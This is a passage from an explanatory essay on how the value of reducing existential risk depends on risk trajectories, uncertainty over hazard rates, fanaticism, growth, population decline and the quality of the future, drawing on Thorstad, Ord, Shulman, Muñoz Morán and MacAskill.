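A higher r has two opposing effects on the crucial factor. A relative cut removes more percentage points from this century's risk, but humanity is less likely to survive the remaining perilous centuries. To see which effect is stronger, we can look at how r(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> changes as r rises. Its slope is

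(1 − r)<sup>N−2</sup>(1 − Nr)

The slope is positive as long as r is below 1/N. In a two-century perilous period, a higher risk therefore makes a relative cut more valuable until the risk reaches 50% per century. At Ord's estimate of one in six, as Grilo noted, the perilous period has to be shorter than 600 years for a higher risk to have this effect. (The gain within the perilous period also rises with r, which moves the peak slightly above 1/N, but the difference is negligible when the later risk is very low.)

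The next table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk when the post-peril risk is 0.01%.

| Risk per century during the perilous period | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20v | 19.6v | 16.7v | 7.5v |
| 10% | 100v | 90v | 38.8v | 0.7v |
| 20% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |
| 50% | 500v | 250v | 1.1v | 0.1v |
| 80% | 800v | 160v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The value of the cut rises in proportion to the risk if only this century is dangerous. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the value peaks at a risk of about 10% per century, and if it lasts fifty, at about 2%. A long perilous period also lowers the value much less when the risk is moderate. At 2% per century, humanity has a 36% chance of surviving fifty centuries, so a cut made now still has a reasonable chance of leading to a safe future.

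An absolute cut never becomes more valuable as risk rises, because it removes the same number of percentage points at every level. But if the perilous period is short, the cut loses little of its value. With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, a cut of one percentage point is worth 98v if the risk during the perilous centuries is 2% and 80v if it is 20%. In the Simple Model, the same increase in risk reduces the value of the cut by 90%.

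### If the danger returns

The model assumes that risk stays low forever once it has fallen. Rethink Priorities lists several ways this kind of argument could fail, including one in which humanity survives the present dangers with the help of advanced AI but does not survive a later "great filter". Muñoz Morán suggests that escaping the dying Sun or meeting powerful, unfriendly aliens could be such a filter. The danger could also return much sooner, because nobody has shown that today's most destructive technologies will be the last.

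If humanity has a probability q of surviving a second perilous period, the expected value of everything after that period is multiplied by q. Suppose risk is 20% per century for two centuries, 0.01% for the next ten, 20% for two more, and 0.01% from then on. Then q is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 102.5v, compared with 160v if there were no second perilous period. About 0.2v of the 102.5v comes from the centuries before the second period ends.

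This calculation assumes that the cut has no effect on q. Some actions might also help humanity survive the second period. For example, an institution set up to control one dangerous technology might still exist when another appears, and would then be worth more than the calculation shows.

Muñoz Morán simulates a case of this kind. He states that a second filter lowers the value of reducing risk by about 25%, but in his results for constant value per year, it lowers that value by about 18% when the reduction lasts 500 years or less. When the reduction lasts 2,000 years, a second filter raises its value by about 22%, probably because the reduction is still in effect when the second filter arrives and so makes both dangerous periods safer.

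One more perilous period therefore leaves most of the value intact, but many such periods would not. For this reason, Thorstad argues that the form of the hypothesis matters. A permanent fall in risk would greatly raise the value of protecting the distant future, while a fall that leaves humanity open to repeated surges would raise it much less.

The more often the danger returns, the less the 10% cut is worth. If every ten centuries at 0.01% risk are followed by two at 20%, and this cycle repeats forever, the cut is worth only about half a century of human life. If the safe intervals last a thousand centuries instead of ten, it is worth about 36 centuries, even though humanity will almost certainly die out eventually in either case.

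## Weighing many possible risk trajectories at once

Each calculation so far assumes a single risk trajectory. Nobody knows which trajectory is the real one, so anyone deciding how much to spend on reducing risk has to give each possibility a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Averaging the possible risks and putting the result into a model can give badly wrong answers.

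### Why an average hazard rate misleads

Suppose we think risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. The world is worth 4v in the first case and 9,999v in the second, so its expected value is about 5,000v. The average of the two rates is about 10%, and a world with a constant 10% risk is worth only 9v. At that rate, humanity would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving a hundred centuries. The correct figure is almost 50%, because humanity would very probably survive that long if the risk is 0.01%.

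The mistake is to average the rates instead of the chances of survival. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, made the same point about interest rates. Economists use such rates to convert future benefits into present ones, and nobody knows what the right rate will be in a few centuries. If the rate is r<sub>j</sub> in scenario j, a dollar received t years from now is worth e<sup>−r<sub>j</sub>t</sup> today. With a probability p<sub>j</sub> for each scenario, its expected present value is

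A(t) = p<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−r<sub>1</sub>t</sup> + p<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−r<sub>2</sub>t</sup> + … + p<sub>n</sub>e<sup>−r<sub>n</sub>t</sup>

The effective discount rate is the rate at which A(t) shrinks. It is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its term in the sum, and the terms with the highest rates shrink fastest. If r<sub>1</sub> is the lowest rate, the weight of any other rate r<sub>j</sub> relative to it is (p<sub>j</sub>/p<sub>1</sub>)e<sup>−(r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>)t</sup>, which falls towards zero. The effective rate therefore falls over time towards the lowest rate that has nonzero probability.

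For example, a million dollars in 300 years is worth about $50,000 today at a discount rate of 1% and about 31 cents at 5%. If the two rates are equally likely, it is worth about $25,000. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give $123.

Survival follows the same formula, with hazard rates in place of interest rates. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's argument, applies the formula to the Stern Review's extinction rate of 0.1% a year. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng considers that rate at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, humanity's expected survival time is about 5,500 years, the same as under a constant rate of 0.018%, which is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

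Carl Shulman used Weitzman's result against models with constant risk in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022) and again in reply to Thorstad. He thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robust condition with a near-zero risk of catastrophe. Doubt about whether it will reduces the value of the future by a constant factor. If we are certain that risk is 0.01% in every century, the world is worth 9,999v. If we have only 1% credence in this and otherwise expect a constant 20%, the world is still worth about 104v, or 26 times its value if the 20% risk were certain. Shulman concluded that Thorstad's argument requires far more than 99% confidence that humanity will never reach such a condition.

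A reply in the discussion of *The discount rate is not zero* objects that Weitzman assumed, without justification, that people should compare costs and benefits at their present value. The economist Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that comparing them at their future value reverses the result, so the effective discount rate rises towards the highest possible rate. This is a difficulty for investments, because money can be valued at different dates, but it does not affect calculations of humanity's chance of survival. By the rules of probability, humanity's chance of surviving a thousand centuries is the average of its chances under each hypothesis, weighted by our credence in each.

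### Surviving as evidence that risk is low

The effective hazard rate falls because surviving many centuries is evidence that humanity is in the world where the risk was low all along. The table shows how our credences should change in the example if we learn only that humanity has survived.

| Centuries survived | Credence that risk is 20% | Chance of catastrophe in the next century |
|---|---|---|
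| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.24% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 0.01% |

One of Thorstad's online readers compared this to forecasting a basketball season. If we expect a team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, it was probably better than we thought rather than repeatedly lucky. A forecast that treats every game as an independent 30% chance ignores the possibility that we misjudged the team. The reader calculated that forecasts of this kind gave three of the thirty NBA teams less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning as many games as they did that season.

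Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out the general mathematics. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have longer futures ahead of them the longer they have already lasted. People often explain it by saying that these things grow more robust with age, but Ord shows that uncertainty alone can produce it. Suppose something has a constant hazard rate, and we consider every rate from zero up to some maximum K equally likely. Averaging over the possible rates gives a chance of surviving t years of

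S(t) = (1 − e<sup>−Kt</sup>)/(Kt)

When Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt) and the effective hazard rate is close to 1/t, so something that has lasted t years has about an even chance of lasting another t years.

The effective rate can fall without any change in the object itself. In Ord's example, a radioactive atom of an unknown kind is no more stable after surviving a year than it was at the start, but we have more reason to think it belongs to a stable kind. The effective rate can fall even when the true hazard is rising, as long as the hazard rises no faster than a power of time. This does not happen if the hazard grows exponentially. If the possible rates have a positive floor, the effective rate falls only until it settles at that floor.

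This only weakly supports optimism about humanity, partly because the answer depends on when we start counting. The rule gives us an even chance of surviving another 200,000 years if we count from the appearance of modern humans, but about another eighty if we count from the first nuclear weapons.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a similar rule, which assumes that we are observing a thing at a random moment in its lifetime. If so, there is a 95% chance that it will last for a further 1/39 to 39 times its present age. For modern humans, that is about 5,000 to 7.8 million more years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) criticizes Gott's rule for ignoring what we already know about how long similar things last. The rule is least accurate when a long period with a low death rate leads to rapid extinction, as in an individual human life. Pessimists fear the same pattern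 for humanity as a whole, with a sudden increase in danger after a long and fairly safe past.

### The value of the world and the value of acting

Averaging over hazard rates greatly increases the value of the world, but it need not increase the value of making this century safer. In the earlier example of two worlds with constant risks of 20% and 0.01%, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v in both, because the level of risk cancels out in the Simple Model. The expected value of the cut is therefore 0.1v, even though the expected value of the world is about 5,000v.

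An easy mistake is to multiply the average reduction in risk by the average value of survival. The average risk this century is about 10%, so a 10% cut removes about one percentage point. Multiplying that by the average value of surviving the century, about 5,000v, gives 50v, which is 500 times too high. This calculation combines the large reduction in risk from one world with the long future from the other. When the action prevents a catastrophe, it almost always does so in the world where risk is 20%, where survival is worth only 5v.

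In the online discussion of Thorstad's argument, a participant called Linch, who credited a friend with the point, warned against the same mistake of combining the reduction in risk from worlds that are always vulnerable with the value of the future from worlds that are always safe. Reducing risk matters most in worlds that are vulnerable only for a time.

To see how much those worlds matter, we can let this century's risk differ from the risk in all later centuries. The table compares someone who is sure that present and later risk are equal with someone who thinks present risk is no evidence about later risk.

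| Risk this century | Risk in every later century | Value of a 10% relative cut | Credence if the two are always equal | Credence if they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.1v | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 200v | 0% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 0.00005v | 0% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1v | 50% | 25% |
| Expected value of the cut | | | 0.1v | 50v |

So 50v is correct for someone who thinks present and later risk are unrelated. Nearly all of that value comes from the world in which risk is high now and low later.

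Averaging over possible risk levels raises the value of an absolute cut in risk more than that of a relative cut. Lowering this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth 0.0005v if risk is always 20% and 1v if it is always 0.01%, so the average is about 0.5v if the two cases are equally likely. But the value can't exceed v in any world with constant risk, so it can't exceed v in any mixture of those worlds.

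Shulman avoids this mistake because he expects risk to fall within a few centuries. His argument succeeds if worlds that are dangerous now have a reasonable chance of becoming safe, but Weitzman's mathematics does not show that they do.

### How much a low credence is worth

The hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. If risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, a 10% relative cut is worth 160v. If we have only 10% credence in that case and otherwise expect a constant 20%, the cut is still worth about 16v. The next table also includes a case in which later risk falls to one in a billion per century.

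| Credence in a two-century perilous period | Later risk of 0.01% per century | Later risk of one in a billion per century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16v | 1.6 million v |
| 1% | 1.7v | 160,000v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.26v | 16,000v |
| 1 in a million | 0.1v | 16v |

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued on these grounds that Thorstad drew too strong a conclusion from the claim that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. In the second row, with a later risk of 0.01%, the hypothesis is 99% likely to be false, yet it accounts for about 94% of the value. Chappell thinks people often calculate expected value from the most credible model alone. To rule out high stakes, they would need to show that every model with high stakes is extremely improbable.

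Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable, but he offers four reasons for doubt.

The case for reducing existential risk faces many objections, each of which lowers its estimated value by some orders of magnitude. Someone who starts by thinking this work is 10<sup>15</sup> times better than the alternatives, and who gives the time of perils hypothesis a credence of 10<sup>−5</sup>, is left with a factor of 10<sup>10</sup>. Doubts about the moral theory, and about whether the future will be good, lower it further. This argument is strongest against modest versions of the hypothesis. A value of 160v is 1,600 times the 0.1v that the same cut in risk is worth at constant risk, so losing three orders of magnitude almost removes the advantage. But these discounts can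 be combined in full only if the doubts are separate. Someone who discounts the value because danger may return, and again because lasting safety is unlikely, has counted one doubt twice.

Another is that the form of the hypothesis matters, since most of the credence might belong to versions in which the danger returns.

His other two replies concern where the credence comes from. He thinks the prior probability of the hypothesis, before we consider any particular reason to believe it, is lower than one in a million and perhaps one in a billion. Few quantities in nature rise sharply, soon drop to an almost unnoticeable level and stay there forever. Anyone who wants a higher credence therefore needs arguments that risk will fall.

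### The dispute over priors

Linch disputed the very low prior by comparing four possible histories of risk:

1. Risk is low now, as it always has been.
2. Risk has always been high and will stay high.
3. Risk was low, is now high and will stay high.
4. Risk was low, is now high and will become low again.

Someone who thinks existential risk is high this century must think either that it has always been high or that it has risen. Humanity's survival rules out the first, since the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries at 20% risk per century is about 1 in 10<sup>194</sup>. The rise could be permanent or temporary. Linch saw no reason to consider a permanent rise far more likely, and wanted strong arguments for it before giving a temporary one a credence below 10%.

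Another participant answered that this comparison leaves out too many possibilities. Risk might oscillate or wander at random, and its average could then stay high. If large changes are rare, present conditions will probably persist. Thorstad's doubt also concerns only the part of the fourth history in which the danger is short and the later risk very low. Linch admitted that overlooking oscillation was a fairly large mistake, but still thought that priors alone could justify only one to three nines of confidence against the hypothesis (90% to 99.9%). That leaves a credence between 10% and 0.1%. If later risk is 0.01%, the 10% cut is then worth between 16v and 0.26v.

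Linch also considered how an individual's risk of death behaves after a sudden increase. It usually falls back, as it does after an infection or a near miss from a gunshot, and almost nobody faces a one-in-four chance of death in many successive periods. But people who survive a danger rarely end up much safer than before. If humanity resembles them, risk could return to its natural level of about 0.01% per century, but we have no reason to expect it to fall to one in a billion. The comparison is uncertain because an infection is a temporary disturbance from which the body tends to recover, whereas new technology may change the world permanently.

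A further argument rests on imagining that we wake from frozen sleep in the 41st century. Most of us would probably expect the world to be less dangerous than it is today, but waking up at all would show that humanity had survived for two thousand years. That same evidence lowers the effective hazard rate in a mixture of constant-risk worlds, where a 10% cut in risk is worth only 0.1v. Expecting survivors to find themselves safe therefore doesn't show that risk is likely to fall.

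Thorstad later argued that defenders of the hypothesis too readily give it a "nontrivial" probability. We can invent many high-stakes stories about the future, such as one in which a tyrant forces everyone to listen to Christmas carols forever. Since most of these stories contradict one another, nearly all must have tiny probabilities. He would give the carol story a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. A commenter objected that the time of perils is a much less specific story. The commenter added that people want to avoid catastrophe and will try to achieve safety, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. This is a good reason to treat the two stories differently, although wanting safety does not guarantee it.

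However, assigning small credences by habit is dangerous. Another commenter imagined asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, the 20th or the 200th power of distance. If 60% choose the 2nd, which is correct, and the rest split evenly between the other two, the average answer is about the 45th power. Even if we reduce each wrong answer to about 3%, the average is still above the 9th. Extreme possibilities dominate an average unless their weights are small enough, and someone who knows little about a subject can't tell how small they need to be.

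Both sides are therefore partly right. Neither ten per cent nor one in a billion is a default probability that the hypothesis should get until somebody refutes it. Priors about the shapes of curves depend heavily on which shapes we list and how we divide them up. The participant who raised oscillation thought the exercise had little value for this reason. The risk comes mainly from technology, so he thought an estimate that ignores how technology will develop leaves out most of the evidence.

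### When small probabilities become fanatical

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a good enough outcome can justify a gamble however unlikely that outcome is. Ranking actions by expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Someone who strictly maximizes expected value might hand over their savings to a stranger who promises an astronomically large reward, because even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest could outweigh the loss.

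Some writers avoid this by ignoring probabilities below a threshold. According to Thorstad, the Marquis de Condorcet set the threshold at around one in 100,000, Émile Borel at one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton at 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. Greaves and MacAskill reply that efforts to protect the distant future need not involve tiny probabilities. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet for the ride isn't considered fanatical. They suggest that a billion dollars of well-directed spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI.

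But preventing a catastrophe secures a long future only if risk later falls. Suppose the chance of success is 1 in 100,000 and humanity must then survive one more century at 20% risk. If we treat these chances as independent of the time of perils hypothesis, the probability that the spending secures a long and safe future is:

- about 1 in 1.25 million if our credence in the hypothesis is 10%;
- about 1 in 125 million if it is one in 1,000;
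- about 1 in 125 trillion if it is one in a billion.

At 10% credence, the gamble resembles the cyclist's helmet. At one in a billion, it still passes Monton's threshold but falls far below the other two. A $1,000 donation would have about a millionth of the effect of the whole sum, so the answer also depends on whether we assess each gift separately or all of them together. The benefits to people alive today do not depend on the hypothesis.

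Rejecting fanaticism creates its own problems. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) considers critics who think the long-term future should not decide our most important choices, even if we had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people. He proves a series of impossibility results showing that this position is incompatible with various other principles. His results apply to critics who reject longtermism on moral grounds without looking closely at the facts, but not to those who think the facts are unfavourable because later risk will stay high.

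Even a person with substantial credence in the hypothesis may rely on small probabilities without noticing. A commenter on Thorstad's argument pointed out that Weitzman's reasoning also applies to risk after the perilous period, which could be far below 0.01%. Suppose we have 10% credence in a two-century perilous period and think that, if it occurs, later risk per century is 90% likely to be 0.01%, 9% likely to be one in a million and 1% likely to be one in a billion. A 10% relative cut in this century's risk is then worth about 16,000v, and 99% of this comes from the one-in-a-billion case, to which we assign an overall probability of only one in 1,000.

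Ord warns that averages of this kind depend on durations far beyond any we have evidence about, and that some unknown process could shorten those durations. In this example, leaving out the one-in-a-billion case lowers the value of the cut from about 16,000v to about 158v.

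## How the size and quality of the future change the result

Every calculation so far has given each century of human life the same value, v. Later centuries might be worth much more, because more people could be alive and their lives could be longer and better. They might instead be worth less than the present century, or be bad on balance.

### Value that grows from century to century

*High risk, low reward* begins with linear growth, in which this century is worth v, the next 2v and the i-th iv. With a constant risk r, the value of the world is

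V[W] = v(1 − r) + 2v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + 3v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + …

This series is the Simple Model's series, plus the same series without its first term, plus the same series without its first two terms, and so on. Their sums are v(1 − r)/r, v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup>/r, v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup>/r and so on, which add up to v(1 − r)/r<sup>2</sup>. Holmes's identity still applies, so cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fr/(1 − r) times this total, which is fv/r.

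*High risk, low reward* repeats the calculation for quadratic and cubic growth. The last three columns of the table give the value of a 10% cut at different levels of constant risk.

| Growth | Value of century i | Value of a cut by a fraction f | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | v | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | iv | fv/r | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | i<sup>2</sup>v | fv(2 − r)/r<sup>2</sup> | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
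| Cubic | i<sup>3</sup>v | fv(r<sup>2</sup> − 6r + 6)/r<sup>3</sup> | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

With linear growth, the cut is worth 100 times as much at a risk of 0.2% per century as at 20%. The ratio is about 11,000 with quadratic growth and more than a million with cubic growth. Faster growth widens the gap because it puts more of the future's value in later centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk is high. With cubic growth, the hundredth century is worth a million v. Humanity has an 82% chance of surviving it at a risk of 0.2%. At 20% the chance is about one in five billion, so that century adds only 0.0002v to the value of the world.

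Growth also makes the time of perils hypothesis matter far more. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, the 10% cut is worth 160v with no growth, about 1.6 million v with linear growth, 32 billion v with quadratic growth and nearly 10<sup>15</sup>v with cubic growth. A credence in the hypothesis as low as Thorstad's one in a billion adds almost nothing to the value of the cut with linear growth, but about 960,000v with cubic growth.

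### Spreading through space

The usual argument for cubic growth is that a civilisation might spread from Earth in every direction at a steady speed, so the volume it has settled would grow with the cube of time. Thorstad examines a model of this kind by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One provides 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) for certain, roughly what the best global health programmes achieve. The other raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by p, which is about two in a hundred trillion based on the model's other figures.

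After those thousand years, people begin to settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected value of the second option is

p × ∫ (v<sub>e</sub> + v<sub>s</sub>n(st)) e<sup>−rt</sup> dt

Here v<sub>e</sub> is the yearly value of life on Earth, v<sub>s</sub> is the yearly value of life around one settled star (a twentieth as much), and n(st) is the number of stars that settlers moving at speed s have reached after t years. The rate r is the yearly chance of what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether the money worked. The main example is a later extinction. The model leaves out any effect that settling space might have on r.

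The second option is better if r is below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.34% per century. Since n(st) grows with the cube of time, the value from the stars is proportional to s<sup>3</sup>/r<sup>4</sup>. Raising r from 1.34% to the pessimists' 20% per century divides that value by more than 70,000.

Thorstad thinks Tarsney's settlement speed is too high. Settlers who find plenty of land and resources have little reason to leave until their new home is crowded. He assumes that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up and that the next star is five light-years away, which gives an average speed of 0.5% of the speed of light. This is a twentieth of Tarsney's figure, so at any given time people would have settled only 1/8,000 as many stars. The yearly risk must then be lower by a factor of the fourth root of 8,000, or a little over nine, and the threshold falls to about 0.145% per century.

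The simple cubic rule is generous compared with Tarsney's assumptions. Twenty centuries from now, a century is worth 8,000v under the i<sup>3</sup> rule. By then Tarsney's settlers have been travelling for a thousand years and have reached about a hundred stars, so the century is worth only about 6v. Under his assumptions, the 10% cut is worth about 0.13v at a constant risk of 20% per century, instead of 60.5v. Expansion through space adds almost nothing to the value of the cut at that risk, because humanity will probably die out before expansion starts. At 0.2%, the cut is worth about 380,000v, or 48v with Thorstad's slower settlers.

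Cubic growth cannot continue forever. Settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the edge of the galaxy after about 1.3 million years, and stars are thousands of times sparser beyond it.

### Exponential growth and physical ceilings

Economies grow exponentially, by a percentage each year, so we might expect value to do the same. If each century is worth *a* times as much as the one before, and *r* is the risk per century, the expected value of the world is finite only when *a*(1 − *r*) is less than one. At a 20% risk, the limit is growth of 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year. Faster growth makes the expected value infinite, because value grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks.

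*High risk, low reward* argues that endless exponential growth is implausible. At 2.1% a year, average income would pass 10<sup>100</sup> dollars within 110 centuries, which no economist forecasts. The last few centuries of exponential growth are also an exception, since growth was much slower for most of history. Even if incomes kept growing exponentially, welfare might not. Thorstad points out that Elon Musk is over a million times richer than him but hardly a million times better off. Value could keep pace with the economy if population did, but in rich countries population no longer grows in step with income.

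A more realistic path is logistic growth, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The height of that ceiling then matters a great deal. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. That future could be worth more than the present century because it could last for many more centuries, and because an average century could be far better or more populous than ours. Ord thinks each of these two factors might be a billion or more, and their product more than a billion billion.

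If the present century is worth a billionth of what a century could be, we learn very little from a limit of one present century. This is a serious objection to treating v as a natural limit on the value of reducing risk. But Ord's product is the value of a particular future in which humanity lasts that long and its centuries become that valuable. He leaves the chance of reaching such a future, which depends on risk and timing, for a separate step.

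Suppose every century is worth v until humanity reaches a ceiling of a billion v. The ceiling matches estimates Thorstad quotes from Greaves and MacAskill, in which the Solar System could support a billion times as many lives as Earth. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk.

| Centuries before humanity reaches the ceiling | Constant risk of 20% | Constant risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
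| 10 | 11 million v | 98 million v |
| 50 | 1,400v | 90 million v |
| 100 | 0.12v | 82 million v |

A delay of ninety centuries removes nearly all the value if the risk is 20% per century, and about a sixth if it is 0.2%. But the top row is a counterexample to Thorstad's view that high constant risk rules out astronomical value even with growth. If humanity reached a very high ceiling within a thousand years, reducing risk now would be worth millions of times the value of the present century, even if risk never fell.

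Value would have to grow by about 2.1% a year to become a billion times greater in a thousand years. This is close to recent rates of economic growth, but the value of human life, not just income, would have to grow that fast. Since nobody can enjoy life a billion times as much as we do, most of the increase would have to come from a vastly larger population. Thorstad's estimates leave out minds that run on computers, whose numbers might grow much faster than ours, because it is unclear whether such minds are possible and how much their lives would be worth.

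### Twenty combinations of risk and value

Muñoz Morán combines four possible paths for risk with five for value. Risk can stay constant, follow a time of perils, pass through two separate filters, or decay exponentially towards a floor. Value can stay constant or grow linearly, quadratically, cubically or logistically. The table shows the value of cutting risk by 0.01% of its level for five years, measured in years of the world at its current value.

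| Course of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two filters | 0.007 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Decay to a floor | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The largest result is about a hundred million times the smallest. In the time of perils row, changing from constant to cubic value multiplies the result by about six million (Muñoz Morán gives 11 million in his text). With constant value, a time of perils raises the result only 18-fold, partly because the risk he assumes after the perils is still about 1% per century, far higher than the strong version of the hypothesis allows.

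With logistic growth, the result is 180 years even under constant risk, because value rises very rapidly early in the simulation. Muñoz Morán notes that advanced AI might cause such a rise. He also calls the cubic path quite optimistic for the near future, since it makes the next century eight times as valuable as this one, and the following century 27 times as valuable as this one.

All twenty values are finite, even if the universe lasts forever. The proof compares each period's contribution with the one before. If risk settles at a level above zero, the chance of survival eventually shrinks by a fixed proportion each period. Polynomial growth (linear, quadratic or cubic) slows in percentage terms, and logistic growth stops. Each contribution therefore ends up smaller than the last by a nearly constant factor, which makes their sum finite.

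Because every scenario has a finite value, we can compare them, which would be hard if several were infinite. Rethink Priorities adds that even a minuscule credence in one scenario will therefore not overshadow the rest. This is true only in the sense that no scenario has infinite value. If we give the largest result a credence of one in 1,000 and the smallest the rest, the largest still supplies more than 99.99% of the average.

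The proof also doesn't show that the real value is finite. Muñoz Morán acknowledges that it fails if risk decays to zero or if value grows exponentially without a ceiling. In the online discussion of his report, a commenter attributed the finite results to the floor on risk. The report's accompanying notebook sets that floor at 0.01% a year, which leaves humanity about a 1 in 10<sup>43</sup> chance of surviving another million years after the perils end. The commenter thought this amounted to assuming that a long-lived technological civilisation is impossible.

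Another commenter noted that the average can be infinite even if every possibility has a finite value. Suppose that the risk per century, r, is constant and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 20%. The world then has infinite expected value. Without growth, a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth only 0.1v. With linear growth, the cut is worth 0.1v/r, which rises so fast as r approaches zero that the cut's expected value is infinite too.

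### A population that shrinks

The growth models assume that later centuries will be more valuable, and the main reason to expect this is population growth. The third mistake Thorstad alleges in the mathematics of existential risk is treating an estimate of how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support as a forecast of how many there will be.

For most of history, population grew whenever food and other resources allowed. Industrial societies could support many more people than they have, but people in them choose to have fewer children. The average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from over five in 1965 to about 2.3. A population shrinks in the long run if this number stays below about two, and in 2022 it was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.1 in South Korea. Thorstad reports that demographers are fairly confident the world's population will peak at no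 more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then decline.

The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears have extended population projections over the next two thousand years. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, each generation will be about five-sixths as large as the one before, and all later generations combined will have only about five times as many people as the present one. According to Thorstad, they calculate that at most twenty to thirty billion people are still to be born, even if nothing ever threatens humanity's survival. A fertility rate of 1.8 gives about thirty billion.

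This would remove most of the future lives that Bostrom counts. If thirty billion lives remain, reducing the risk of immediate extinction by 10<sup>−8</sup> saves 300 lives in expectation, rather than a hundred million. Low risk in later centuries could not make up the difference, because few people would be left to benefit from it.

People who expect birth rates to recover commonly argue that groups with many children might become a growing share of humanity, or that technology might make it easier to raise a family. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that children often don't adopt their parents' views about family size. Birth rates also fell even as washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours made parenthood easier.

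These replies make a quick recovery doubtful, but they can't support a forecast for two thousand years. Fertility has more than halved in about sixty years, so it can change greatly within a few generations. If there is a 1% chance that population eventually settles at a billion and stays there for as long as Bostrom supposes, the expected number of future lives is about 10<sup>14</sup>, still thousands of times the projected thirty billion. Depopulation therefore reduces the value of survival roughly in proportion to how confident we are that it will never end. Thorstad asks readers to stay uncertain about such long forecasts, but adds that doubting the decline doesn't require expecting humanity to fill every habitable place.

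### When survival brings a poor future

All twenty of Muñoz Morán's scenarios assume that the future always has positive value, as he confirmed to a reader. He leaves negative futures for later work. The value conditional on survival includes the average quality of the futures in which humanity survives, so every result is proportional to that quality.

MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying our chance of surviving by the value of the future if we do. He illustrates this with an 80% chance of surviving this century and a future that, if we survive, is expected to be 10% as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. If that best future scores 100, the current expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

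| Change | Chance of surviving | Average quality | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Remove a tenth of the risk | 82% | 10 | 8.2 |
| Remove all the risk | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Raise quality by one point | 80% | 11 | 8.8 |
| Achieve the best future whenever humanity survives | 80% | 100 | 80 |

Removing every risk adds two points, while closing the gap in quality adds 72. One extra point of quality is worth four times as much as a 10% cut in risk. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) concludes that it is not enough to avoid futures with almost no value, such as extinction or a takeover by AI systems that don't share human goals. He thinks improving the quality of the future is a larger and more neglected problem than avoiding such futures, though progress on it is probably harder, and he supports both as priorities of roughly similar importance.

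We cannot infer from the size of the gap how much of it anyone can close. Ord explains that preventing extinction is an unusually good way to affect the distant future because extinction could happen soon, nobody could recover from it, and people can act together to prevent it. A gain in quality, however, affects the distant future only if it survives what later generations do. Improving a society's values today adds little if those values would have improved anyway or if the improvement will soon be lost. This objection is weaker if institutions or values will soon become fixed for a very long time, because early improvements could then last.

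In an online summary of his chapter, *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, Ord names four kinds of change to compare with reducing existential risk: advancements, speed-ups, gains and enhancements. An enhancement raises the value of every later moment by the same proportion. In MacAskill's example, a 1% enhancement raises the quality of the future from 10 to 10.1 and is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8%. The choice between them depends on which costs less and whether the enhancement would last.

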